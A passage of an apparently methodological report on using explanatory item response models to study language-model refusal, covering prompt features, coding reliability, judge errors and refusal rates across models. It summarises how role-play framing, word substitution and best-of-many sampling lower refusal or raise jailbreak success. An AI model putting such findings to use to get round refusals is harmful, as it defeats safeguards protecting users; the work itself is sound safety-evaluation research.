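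Features can explain a sizable share of the variance and still leave individual prompts very hard to predict. In an invented example, the item variance falls from 3.0 without features to 1.8 with them, so the features explain 40%. A language model with θ = 0.5 then has a predicted 62% chance of refusing a prompt whose features predict b = 0. The residuals have a standard deviation of √1.8, or 1.34, so 95% of prompts with these features have a b between −2.63 and 2.63. Across these prompts, the language model's chance of refusing ranges from 11% to 96%.

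| Explained variance | Residual item variance | 95% range around a prediction of 62% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 5% to 98% |
| 40% | 1.8 | 11% to 96% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 27% to 88% |
| 95% | 0.15 | 44% to 78% |

The range shrinks slowly because its width in logits depends on the standard deviation, and explaining 40% of the variance reduces the standard deviation by only 23%. These ranges are calculated as if the weights and θ were known exactly, so real ranges would be wider.

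The features predict averages much better. Over many prompts with these codes, the residuals largely cancel, and the language model would refuse about 60% of them. (The average is slightly below 62% because the logistic curve is steeper towards 50% than towards 100%, so prompts that are harder to refuse than expected lower the rate more than easier ones raise it.) The same weights can therefore forecast the refusal rate on a new benchmark well even when they predict single prompts poorly.

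### Features of prompts, of language models or of both

An analyst can also use features of the respondents to explain θ. In the formula below, each w is a feature of language model j, such as its developer or size, each λ is that feature's weight, and u_j is the part of its refusal propensity that the features do not explain:

θ_j = w_j1 λ_1 + w_j2 λ_2 + … + u_j

Wilson and De Boeck sort item response models by which side has features. Their four types, with refusal as the application, are as follows.

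| Features of | Type | Refusal propensity, θ | Refusal difficulty, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | doubly descriptive (Rasch model) | no predictors | one value per prompt |
| language models | person explanatory | weighted sum plus u_j | one value per prompt |
| prompts | item explanatory (LLTM) | no predictors | weighted sum |
| both | doubly explanatory | weighted sum plus u_j | weighted sum |

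In this original scheme, respondents have an error term and items do not. Wilson and De Boeck point out that this asymmetry is unnecessary. Adding ε_i to the last two rows removes it.

Features can explain the differences between items much better than the differences between people, or the reverse. In the survey on verbal aggression, the four item features accounted for nearly 90% of the variance between items, while a person's general tendency to anger had a significant effect on θ but accounted for only about 4% of the variance between people. The same could happen with prompts and language models, so an analysis of refusals should report the variance explained separately for each.

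Clusters of similar language models in the sample can bias marginal estimates, and respondent features also help with this. De Boeck and colleagues note that when the regression includes group membership, only the part it leaves unexplained, u_j, has to follow a normal curve.

### Weights that differ between language models

So far role-play has shifted every language model by the same number of logits. Rijmen and De Boeck (2002), in *The Random Weights Linear Logistic Test Model*, relaxed this by letting some or all of the feature weights vary from person to person, and applied the result to a test of deductive reasoning. With a residual for each prompt, the equation is

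ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_j − (c + q_i1 η_j1 + … + q_ip η_jp + ε_i)

where η_jk = η_k + v_jk. The weight of feature k for language model j is the average weight, η_k, plus a deviation, v_jk, drawn from a normal curve.

Suppose the role-play weight has an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.6 across language models. The weight would then lie between about −0.1 and 2.3 for 95% of them. Role-play would make some refuse far less often and others only slightly less often, and it would make about 3% of them refuse more often.

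The framing can then change which language model is stricter. Suppose Model E has θ = 1.0 and a role-play weight of 2.0, while Model F has θ = 0.5 and a weight of 0.5. On a plain request with b = 0, E refuses 73% of the time and F 62%. On the role-play version, E refuses 27% of the time and F 50%. A single θ per language model can't describe both comparisons. Rijmen and De Boeck's model is therefore a special case of a multidimensional item response model, in which each random weight is another trait of the respondent alongside θ.

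Ignoring this variation makes the standard error of the average weight too small, just as ignoring the residuals of prompts does. If the weight has a standard deviation of 0.6 across language models, a sample of 30 language models gives a standard error of at least 0.6/√30, or 0.11, however many prompts each one answers. With 10 language models, the minimum is 0.19. A general claim about role-play therefore needs many language models as well as many prompts.

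### Features that change discrimination

A feature can also affect how sharply prompts separate strict language models from permissive ones. Gilbert and colleagues give discrimination a regression of its own, next to the one for difficulty. For refusal, with one feature x_i, such as role-play, the equations are

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a_i (θ_j − b_i)

b_i = c + x_i η + ε_i

ln(a_i) = γ_0 + x_i γ_1 + ζ_i

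The logarithm keeps every discrimination positive and lets us convert γ_1 into a percentage change. The model includes a residual, ζ_i, because features rarely explain discrimination perfectly either. In the two surveys of preschool children where negative items discriminated less, γ_1 was −0.26 and −0.40, so their discrimination was 23% and 33% lower.

These results depend partly on the details of the model. When Gilbert and colleagues refitted it with fewer restrictions on how the answer categories were spaced, the 33% reduction held, but the 23% reduction was no longer significant, and a third questionnaire now showed significantly higher discrimination for negative items. Explaining difficulty and discrimination together is harder than explaining difficulty alone, and any similar finding about refusal would need the same kind of check.

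When discriminations vary, η is still a change in b, but the analyst has to multiply it by a_i to get the change in the log-odds of refusal. On one of the questionnaires, a framing effect of 1.39 on the location scale came to 1.67 in log-odds, because the average negative item had a discrimination of 1.20. Weights from a two-parameter model and a Rasch-type model are therefore in different units unless the discrimination is 1.

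A change in discrimination is hard to distinguish from a random weight that is related to θ. Suppose stricter language models respond more to role-play, so that the weight for language model j is 1.1 + 0.3 θ_j. For a plain request of difficulty b, the log-odds of refusing the role-play version are

θ_j − (b + 1.1 + 0.3 θ_j) = 0.7 θ_j − (b + 1.1)

This is a role-play prompt with a discrimination of 0.7, so "strict models are more sensitive to role-play" and "role-play prompts discriminate less" describe the same data. Only the part of the random weight that is unrelated to θ is evidence of a separate trait.

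In *Past perspectives and new opportunities for the explanatory item response model*, a review of research on word reading, Petscher, Compton and colleagues (2020) observe that applications of the model have historically set discrimination to 1 for every item instead of explaining it.

### The formula in standard software

The residual requires only one more term in the lme4 formula from the previous section:

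refusal ~ severity + explicit + roleplay + (1 | language_model) + (1 | prompt)

The last term adds a random shift for each prompt, which is the residual ε. Statisticians call the two random effects crossed, because the same prompts go to many language models and each language model answers many prompts. The other extensions are small changes to this line:

- Deleting the three features gives the item variance without features, which is the denominator in the formula for explained variance.
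- Adding "developer" as a predictor gives a doubly explanatory model.
- Replacing (1 | language_model) with (1 + roleplay | language_model) makes the role-play weight random. The output includes its correlation with the language model's overall tendency to refuse.
- Replacing (1 | prompt) with (-1 + framing | prompt), where "framing" labels each prompt as plain or role-play, gives each group its own residual variance.

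This formula is a generalized linear mixed model, a type of model common throughout the sciences. According to *Item Response Theory*, psychometricians differ from other users of these models mainly in their purpose. A general statistician may include the random effects only because responses from the same source resemble each other, whereas a psychometrician wants the estimates of θ for their own sake.

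Crossed effects take a lot of computation, because the likelihood has to average over every language model and every prompt at once. Approximations seem adequate, at least in a dataset of moderate size. De Boeck estimated the item variance in the survey with four methods, and the estimates ranged only from 1.276 to 1.289.

Gilbert and colleagues used brms, a Bayesian package that can fit both regressions together, to estimate discriminations as well. Fitting the model took hours with 1,000 respondents, whereas a Rasch-type model takes seconds or minutes.

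### An explanatory model of coding agents

In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) applied a model of this kind to 166 runs of coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. The equation is the same as for refusal, but here a 1 means that the agent solved the task, θ is ability, and b is difficulty in the usual sense.

A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the program that supplies its tools and instructions. Bulut split each run's ability into random effects for the language model, the scaffold and the particular pair. On the task side, difficulty depended on one feature, the repository (software project) from which the task came, plus a residual:

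ln(P / (1 − P)) = (model + scaffold + pair) − (c + repository + ε)

The repository explained 7% of the variance in task difficulty. Its effect was highly significant in a likelihood ratio test (a statistic of 35.3 with 11 degrees of freedom), but including it reduced the standard deviation of the residuals by less than 4%. It also improved the AIC but worsened the BIC, two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters. With 83,000 results, significance alone is a poor guide to whether a feature is useful.

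The 87.5% came from the survey on verbal aggression, whose 24 items psychologists wrote to differ on the coded features and on little else. The coding tasks, by contrast, came from real projects, and a project's name describes little of what a task demands. A refusal prompt's subject domain is a similar kind of label, so a benchmark assembled from many sources may well have large residual item variance even after the analyst codes the domain.

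Features are also entangled on the ability side. Across all 166 runs, the language model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 language models appeared in only one scaffold. Overlap like this can leave an ordinary LLTM without a unique solution. A model with random effects always produces an answer, because its assumption of normal distributions fills in what can't be determined from the data. Bulut therefore refitted the model to the 35 runs in which language models and scaffolds were properly crossed. The shares became 81%, 14% and 5%, but the interval for the language model's share was still wide, from 54% to 93%.

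Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark with a better-crossed design, gave 88%, 8% and 4% across 143 runs. For refusal, the system prompt and content filters around a language model would correspond to the scaffold. To separate their effect from the language model's, an evaluator would have to test several language models with the same set of filters.

Bulut checked the method by simulation on 160 artificial leaderboards, each with 15 language models, six scaffolds and either 200 or 500 tasks. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, and the average estimate for a task feature with a true weight of 0.6 was 0.60. The effects of language models and scaffolds were harder to recover. When model-scaffold pairs differed strongly and scaffolds differed little, the estimated scaffold effects correlated at only 0.57 with the true ones. For pairs that had not been run, the 95%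 intervals contained the true ability between 82% and 92% of the time, because six scaffolds are too few to estimate well how much scaffolds vary. The simulations assume that the equation is right, so they do not test whether it fits the real data.

A two-parameter model fitted the SWE-bench results better, but Bulut kept the simpler model because the abilities from the two models correlated at 0.995. That is a good reason if the aim is to rank agents. However, the correlation does not show that the choice of model would have equally little effect on the weights of task features, which are the main result in a study of refusal difficulty.

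Faulty records can also distort the variances. Two further runs had files that marked all or most tasks as unsolved, although their reported scores were 69.6% and 52.8%. Including them would have raised the pair variance from 0.29 to 1.67. In a refusal dataset, a failed connection could have a similar effect if it were recorded as 500 refusals or as none.

The model predicted fairly well how new combinations of a language model and a scaffold would perform. In 36 held-out runs, the language model and the scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but never together. For these runs, the predicted share of solved tasks was off by 7.4 percentage points on average. The predictions used task difficulties estimated from other agents' results and left out the repository. They therefore concern new agents on familiar tasks, whereas prompt features are attractive mainly because they might predict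 the difficulty of a prompt that no language model has yet answered.

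## How are prompts coded and answers scored?

An explanatory model uses two tables, the design matrix and the response matrix, and someone has to fill in both by judgment. Systematic mistakes in either distort the feature weights, and collecting more data of the same kind does not correct this.

### A codebook for prompts

A codebook is a set of written rules for assigning values to each prompt. For refusal, the rules must separate three things that often occur together: the harm a full answer could do, the user's stated intention, and the prompt's wording. "How do I kill a stuck process?" contains an alarming word, but answering it would do no harm. "How can I read my sister's diary without her noticing?" uses ordinary words, but a full answer could do mild harm. Adding "because I want to embarrass her" states an intention without changing the information requested.

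The codebook below is one workable version, with invented examples. Its severity levels come from *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,801 requests that combine text with an image.

| Feature | Value | Definition | Mild example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0 | no harm | a bread recipe |
| | 1 | minor, reversible harm | a rude note to a flatmate |
| | 2 | irreversible harm, short of death | a post revealing a colleague's medical history |
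| | 3 | death or catastrophe | a message urging a friend to drive home drunk |
| Explicit wording | 0 | the prompt does not name the harmful act | "Write a note my flatmate won't enjoy" |
| | 1 | the prompt names the harmful act | "Write a note insulting my flatmate" |
| Stated intent | none | the user gives no purpose | "Write a rude note" |
| | harmful | the stated purpose is to do harm | "… so that he feels awful" |
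| | benign | the stated purpose is legitimate | "… for a lesson on bullying" |
| Role-play | 0 | the user asks directly | "Write a rude note" |
| | 1 | the prompt assigns a character or sets the request in fiction | "You play a grumpy flatmate in a comedy. Write his rude note" |
| Domain | one indicator per subject | the subject of the possible harm | fraud: a fake sick note |

Coders also need a rule for prompts that fit two subjects, because the categories overlap even in established benchmarks such as HarmBench.

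To keep severity separate from wording, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o score the severity of the explicit version of each request, then gave the euphemistic version the same score. A request therefore can't get a lower severity score just because it sounds milder. But a rewording may also change what the user is asking for, and then the shared score is wrong.

Coding severity as a single number treats the levels as evenly spaced, which is doubtful. *CAPSafe* (2026), a benchmark about hazards for AI systems that act in physical settings, used two language models to rate each hazard from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings and cut the scale at 4, 7 and 8.5. The lower two levels are therefore three points wide and the upper two one and a half. With four levels, using a separate indicator for each level above the lowest adds two parameters and is usually safer.

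When a prompt involves several harms, *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses the highest severity instead of the sum, on the grounds that severity is ordered but not additive. Its rubric gives examples for levels 1, 3 and 5 of each category, and the coder uses 2 and 4 for cases in between.

Domain has no order, so it always needs indicator variables. Their coefficients can be extreme when a category contains hardly any refusals. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, the reference language model was Llama2-13b, and two Qwen2.5 models had coefficients of −19.34 relative to it. Taken literally, their odds of refusal were 250 million times lower. A coefficient of this size usually means that one group almost never refused, and its exact value is not very informative.

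### Checking the coders

Researchers usually check the coding by having two people code the same prompts independently. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) did this for 571 of their 1,250 prompt-answer pairs, rating both the prompt and the answer on four severity levels. Two more reviewers helped settle disagreements, and one of the original coders then labeled the remaining pairs using the agreed guidance. This is a sensible use of limited time, but more than half of the labels reflect one person's reading.

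Percentage agreement is a misleading measure when one label is much more common than the others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, had two language models label the same answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance, and they agreed on 89.1%. But most of the answers were refusals, so the two would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

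Larsen's kappa was 0.62, which implies a chance agreement of about 71%, so the two judges achieved 18 of the 29 percentage points available above chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it can handle more than two coders and ordered labels, where confusing levels 1 and 2 counts as a smaller disagreement than confusing 1 and 3. Coders should report agreement separately for each feature, since near-perfect agreement on domain can hide poor agreement on severity. High agreement does not prove that the codes are right, because two coders can make the same mistake.

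Language models code prompts fairly well. Hu and colleagues compared GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.1 with their human labels, using the F1 score, which is high only if a coder finds most of the harmful texts and raises few false alarms. GPT-5 scored 0.87 on prompts but 0.31 on answers, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.81 and 0.35. Harmful answers were rare in this dataset, which makes a high F1 score harder to reach. Of GPT-5's 329 errors on answers, 233 were false alarms. Many of the errors involved educational explanations or alarming words in a harmless context.

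The severity levels in CAPSafe agreed with human rankings for 28 of 30 hazard pairs (93.3%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 98%). Half of the pairs compared non-adjacent levels, which are easier to tell apart. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, recommend another check before any comparison with people. They make trivial changes to the coder's instructions, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms, and measure how much the ratings change.

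### How coding errors change the weights

Random errors in coding a single feature pull its weight toward zero. Suppose that half of the prompts are role-plays, the true weight of role-play is 1.1, and the coder mislabels 10% of each kind. One tenth of each coded group then belongs in the other group, and the difference in average b falls from 1.1 to 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.88. The weight shrinks more when the feature is rare. If only one prompt in ten is a role-play, then at the same error rate half of the prompts coded as role-plays are actually plain, and the expected weight falls to 0.54.

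When two features are related, random coding errors in one can create a false effect for the other. Suppose explicit wording has no effect, and b is 0.8 lower for severe prompts than for mild ones. Half of the prompts are severe, and 80% of the severe prompts and 20% of the mild ones are explicit. If the coder gets severity wrong for a random 10% of prompts, the expected weights are −0.53 for severity and −0.22 for explicit wording. Among prompts with the same severity code, the explicit ones are more likely to be truly severe, so the weight for explicit wording includes part of the effect of severity.

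Systematic coding errors can make a feature's estimated weight too high or too low. If a coder rates prompts as more severe whenever they contain violent words, the severity ratings will partly measure violent wording, and careful statistics cannot fix this. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even 95% accuracy does not prevent bias when the errors are related to the variables under study.

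To correct a regression for errors in a language model's labels, people can code a random sample of the texts, and the differences between their labels and the model's can be used to adjust the estimates. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) tested this on text annotation in general. Regressions on uncorrected model labels produced false positives 30% to 38% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. One correction method restored the 5% rate with as few as 100 human labels. When 1,000 human labels were available, using them alone gave the best balance between false positives and missed effects. For a study of refusal with a few hundred prompts, it may therefore be best to have people code all of them.

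Two refinements could make larger studies cheaper. According to *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), keeping a language model's probability for each label, instead of only the most likely label, can make corrected regressions more precise. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that combines several imperfect labels and needs no human labels.

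### Coding an item's position directly

In an LLTM, the coder supplies each item's features, and their weights are estimated from the responses. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) had the coder supply the item's position directly, so only θ has to be estimated. They also changed the shape of the curve, because too much or too little of a tendency can lead to a bad choice.

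One of their examples offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value. An overly cautious language model takes the $10, and a reckless one takes the long shot. The item therefore has a lower limit, b_l, and an upper limit, b_u, and the chance of choosing well is high between them:

P(success) = A × 1 / (1 + exp(−a′(θ − b_l))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−a′(b_u − θ)))

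The first fraction falls when θ is too low and the second when it is too high. The other two terms depend on r, half the distance between the limits:

a′ = a + exp(1/r) − 1

A = (1 + exp(−a′r))²

They bring the curve to exactly 1 at the midpoint and to roughly one half at each limit, however narrow the band. For the gamble, the limits are −3 and 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a = 1, r is 2 and a′ is 1.65. The chance of success is 100% at θ = −1, 54% at θ = 1 and 17% at θ = 2. If either limit goes to infinity, the equation reduces to the two-parameter model.

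For refusals, the band would describe whether a reply is appropriate, whereas the chance of a refusal rises with θ. A clearly harmful prompt would have only a lower limit, because no level of strictness is too high for it, and a request for a bread recipe would have only an upper limit. A question about medicines would have both limits if the best reply gives some information and withholds the rest.

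Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions beyond one's knowledge), but not refusal. They wrote a rubric for each trait, with definitions and examples for seven levels from −3 to +3, and GPT-4.1 applied the rubrics to 1,412 multiple-choice items. To set an item's lower limit, GPT-4.1 started from 0 and judged whether an agent at level −1 would probably choose the unbiased option, then one at −2, and so on. The last level with a "yes" became the lower limit. GPT-4.1 set the upper limit the same way, going up from 0.

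To test the scale, the researchers instructed twelve language models to show each tendency at seven strengths. The measured θ mostly rose with the instructed strength. The correlation between θ and instructed strength was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency, but in only 4 of the 12 involving introversion.

Adding the propensity codes improved prediction slightly. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, first from codes for the abilities the question requires, then from those codes plus the propensity codes. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). On 360 questions, some of them unanswerable, average AUROC rose from about 0.68 to 0.69. On six ordinary benchmarks, the propensity codes made no significant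 difference when the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. When it had not, they raised AUROC by 0.019 on average and improved prediction for 10 of 12 language models.

The two limits also predicted better than their midpoint alone in most comparisons. One reason is that the midpoint is zero both for items where a tendency is irrelevant and for items that demand perfect neutrality. A codebook for refusal likewise needs a separate code for "does not apply" wherever zero already means something else.

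### Prompts that cross the features

In many benchmarks the features are correlated, because people who write an elaborate role-play usually use it to make a severe request. The invented example below has 100 prompts. In it, b is 1.6 lower for severe prompts than for mild ones, and role-play raises b by 1.1 for both.

| | Mild | Severe | Average b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | b = 0.2 (45 prompts) | b = −1.4 (5 prompts) | 0.04 |
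| Role-play | b = 1.3 (5 prompts) | b = −0.3 (45 prompts) | −0.14 |

Comparing only the row averages gives a role-play weight of −0.18, which wrongly suggests that role-play makes prompts slightly easier to refuse. The difference between these averages includes most of the effect of severity as well as the effect of role-play. With 25 prompts in each cell, the averages would be −0.6 and 0.5, and their difference would be the true weight of 1.1.

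Adding severity to the regression also recovers the role-play weight of 1.1, but the standard error is about 1.7 times as large as with equal cells, because only ten prompts depart from the usual pairing of role-play and severity. The result also depends on accurate severity codes and doesn't adjust for uncoded features, such as length.

A crossed design avoids the problem by including every combination of features in similar numbers. MME-Safety has nine combinations of wording and image type, and each accounts for 10.6% to 11.4% of the items. *DeflectBench* (2026) combines 80 claims with seven framings of a request for fallacious arguments. Because every claim appears in every framing, the effect of the framing can't be due to the choice of claims. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) used a logistic regression to analyse a balanced set of prompts about relationships, and tested whether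 the effects of pairs of features were additive.

Matched pairs, such as the plain and role-play versions of one request described earlier, apply the same idea to a single feature and cancel the effects of the request's other properties, including those nobody coded. But a rewritten prompt often differs in more than the intended feature. A role-play adds length, characters and often an apparent purpose, so the weight reflects all of these changes together. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how readily language models give in to a false answer, handles this problem well. One of its conditions both mentions an earlier answer and asks the model to verify it, and the study reports this condition as a composite, separately from an experiment that varies single factors.

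Crossed prompts can be unnatural, and their proportions differ from those in real use. They are the right prompts for estimating weights, but their average refusal rate does not estimate the rate users encounter.

### Where a refusal begins

Many answers fall between refusal and full compliance. A language model may decline the main request but offer general information, or answer with warnings and leave out details. The Rasch model requires each answer to be scored as 1 or 0, so someone has to choose a cut-off.

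The choice of how to score partial answers can matter more than the prompt's features. In one part of Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 8B refused 83.1% of the time, gave a partial answer 10.9% of the time and complied 5.9% of the time. Its refusal rate is 83% if partial answers count as compliance and 94% if they count as refusals, a difference of more than one logit.

If this shift were the same for every prompt, it would only move the zero of the scale. But the feature weights change when a feature makes partial answers more or less common, as in this invented example.

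| | Refusal | Partial answer | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Role-play | 50% | 35% | 15% |

Role-play has a weight of about +0.85, making prompts harder to refuse, if partial answers count as compliance, but −0.35 if they count as refusals. Analysts should fix the cut-off in advance and report the weights under both cut-offs. They can also keep partial answers as a third category by using a graded response model, the type that Choi and colleagues use for ratings. This model has one curve for the chance of at least a partial refusal and another for the chance of a full refusal.

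Published rules for scoring answers differ. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) counts partial success in obtaining harmful content as success. On the five-level harm scale in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a reply is at level 1 if it declines or redirects, level 2 if it does not act on the harmful request, and level 3 if it engages with the request. A cut between levels 2 and 3 separates safe from unsafe replies, but some replies at level 2 may not be refusals. The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) counts replies that are irrelevant or merely echo the request as refusals, so a prompt that confuses a language model seems easy to refuse.

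### Errors by the judge

The judge that labels the answers is usually another language model. Mu compared six common judges with human labels on two datasets. The best was JADES, which breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the answers in the first dataset and 95.2% in the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

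These figures need some caution, partly because people labelled only 73 of the second dataset's 330 answers as successful attacks, so a judge that called every attack a failure would be right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's judge was right 85.5% of the time on this dataset, but only 64.7% of the attacks it flagged as successful had succeeded. The judges also scored whether an attack succeeded, which is not quite the same as whether the language model refused. The human labels for the first dataset were reasonably reliable, with an alpha of 0.823 among three annotators.

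Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the damage that a judge's errors do. They apply it to attack success rates, but it works equally well for refusals:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real refusals that the judge labels as refusals. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of other answers that it labels as refusals. In one of their examples, two systems have the same true refusal rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more refusals on the first system and has more false positives on the second. These numbers imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second.

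The same thing can happen with two kinds of prompt. If the first pair of error rates held for role-plays and the second for plain prompts, a role-play weight of zero would be estimated as 0.57. Such differences in error rates are plausible because answers in character are often longer and more dramatic than plain ones. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier evidence that two judges often mistook a safe style of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made such errors with other language models.

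If the judge's error rates are the same for all prompts, its errors mostly shrink the weights. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, true refusal rates of 80% and 50% become 74% and 50%, and the difference falls from 1.39 logits to 1.05. In a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), random errors in the outcome labels similarly reduced a true effect of 1.0 to about 0.62, while more accurate annotators whose errors were systematic produced worse bias.

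To correct the rates, an analyst can have people label a sample of answers to each kind of prompt, estimate TPR and FPR for each, and solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. It becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close together, and the uncertainty in the weights has to include the uncertainty in both rates.

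An easier check is to repeat the analysis with a second judge. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), substituting words in harmful prompts lowered the refusal rates of five Qwen3.5 models by 8 to 20 percentage points when one judge scored the responses and by 7 to 19 when another did. The two estimates for any one model differed by at most 2.3 points. This agreement makes the estimated effect of substitution more credible, although two judges can share a bias.

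### Mislabelled prompts

A benchmark's labels can also be wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had presented as violations of AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly acceptable in two. The earlier study had reported its highest attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this category. If coders accept such labels, they record harmless requests as harmful, and harmful requests about politics appear hard to refuse. Translation can introduce further errors, as it did in the multilingual benchmark MultiJail.

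Item response theory can help find these prompts. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions on which better language models were less likely to give the official answer. For each question, they compared the fit of two curves, one in which agreement with the official answer approaches 100% as ability rises and one in which it approaches zero. Across 114 language models and seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled, according to reference labels produced by language models. The errors came from mechanical labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer.

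The equivalent for refusal is a prompt that strict language models refuse less often than permissive ones. Such a prompt is worth checking by hand for a wrong code or a judge's error, but it may be sound. A harmless prompt that looks dangerous could produce this pattern if the strict models in the sample are also better at recognising harmless requests. The method can't find errors in prompts that every language model refuses. Land and Bikel had to drop 8% of their items because all the generative models gave the same answer, and many of these were safety items.

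### Asking more than once

A language model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four language models 20 times each, at four settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. Depending on the language model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one of the three labels.

Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the output should in principle be fixed. Across five runs at that setting, 5% to 12% of Larsen's prompts changed label, partly because the judge was inconsistent. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed between temperature-zero runs because of small numerical differences that depend on which other prompts the computer processes at the same time.

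For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one sample at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. Some subjects need more samples than others. Of the 112 prompts that a keyword search identified as about copyright, 89% had unstable labels, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

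The meaning of a result depends on how the analyst combines several answers to the same prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that compared two attack methods on the same language model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first rate, a scoring model picked the best of 392 answers to each prompt, and the prompt counted as a success if that answer succeeded. The second rate used one answer per prompt. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the two rates measure different things. The researchers say a comparison requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the quantities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning that the prompts and the judge measure them accurately. Likewise, "refused at least once in ten tries" and "refused in most of ten tries" are different measures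 of refusal.

Neither rule is necessary, because the model can use the number of refusals directly. If a language model refuses a prompt k times in n tries, k follows a binomial distribution whose probability comes from the usual equation. In lme4, the outcome becomes a pair of counts:

cbind(refused, answered) ~ severity + explicit + roleplay + (1 | language_model) + (1 | prompt) + (1 | language_model:prompt)

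The last term lets a language model be unusually strict or permissive about a particular prompt. Without it, the standard errors would again be too small.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, extend the two-parameter model to data that are counts for some language models and probabilities for others. They apply it to a multiple-choice exam, where the probability of the correct option can replace a score of 1 or 0. The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value. This is a strong assumption for refusals, because the probability that a reply begins with an apology may differ from the probability that the finished reply is a refusal, especially if the language model reasons first.

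They also point out that querying each language model repeatedly reduces noise but does not add respondents. Twenty answers from each of 30 models still come from only 30 models, so repetition does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between models.

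## How much do severity of harm and explicit wording change refusal?

Severity is how bad the requested outcome would be, and explicit wording is how openly or alarmingly a prompt asks for it. Prompts that request severe harm often use explicit wording, so the two features are easily confounded in the way described earlier.

Most of the studies below report percentages. Unless a regression is named, the logit figures beside them were calculated for this report from those rounded percentages and have no confidence intervals.

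### From harmless to harmful requests

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six commercial language models 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks and counted a response as a refusal only when two judges agreed. Two of the benchmarks allow a comparison by degree of harm. JailbreakBench has harmful requests and harmless ones on similar themes. PHTest consists of automatically generated prompts that look harmful, with 1,149 controversial ones separated from 2,027 harmless ones.

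| Language model | PHTest: harmless | PHTest: controversial | Step in logits | JailbreakBench: harmless | JailbreakBench: harmful | Step in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 0.7 | 4.0% | 71.1% | 4.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.7% | 20.1% | 1.4 | 9.0% | 95.9% | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.0 | 5.0% | 70.1% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.6 | 9.0% | 91.8% | 4.7 |
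| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.8% | 8.4% | 1.2 | 10.0% | 92.8% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.7% | 5.8% | 1.3 | 3.0% | 82.5% | 5.0 |

A step is the rise in the log-odds of refusal, which equals the fall in b. The step from harmless to harmful is three to six times as large as the step from harmless to controversial. The step from harmless to harmful is similar across the six models, although they refuse between 70% and 96% of harmful requests.

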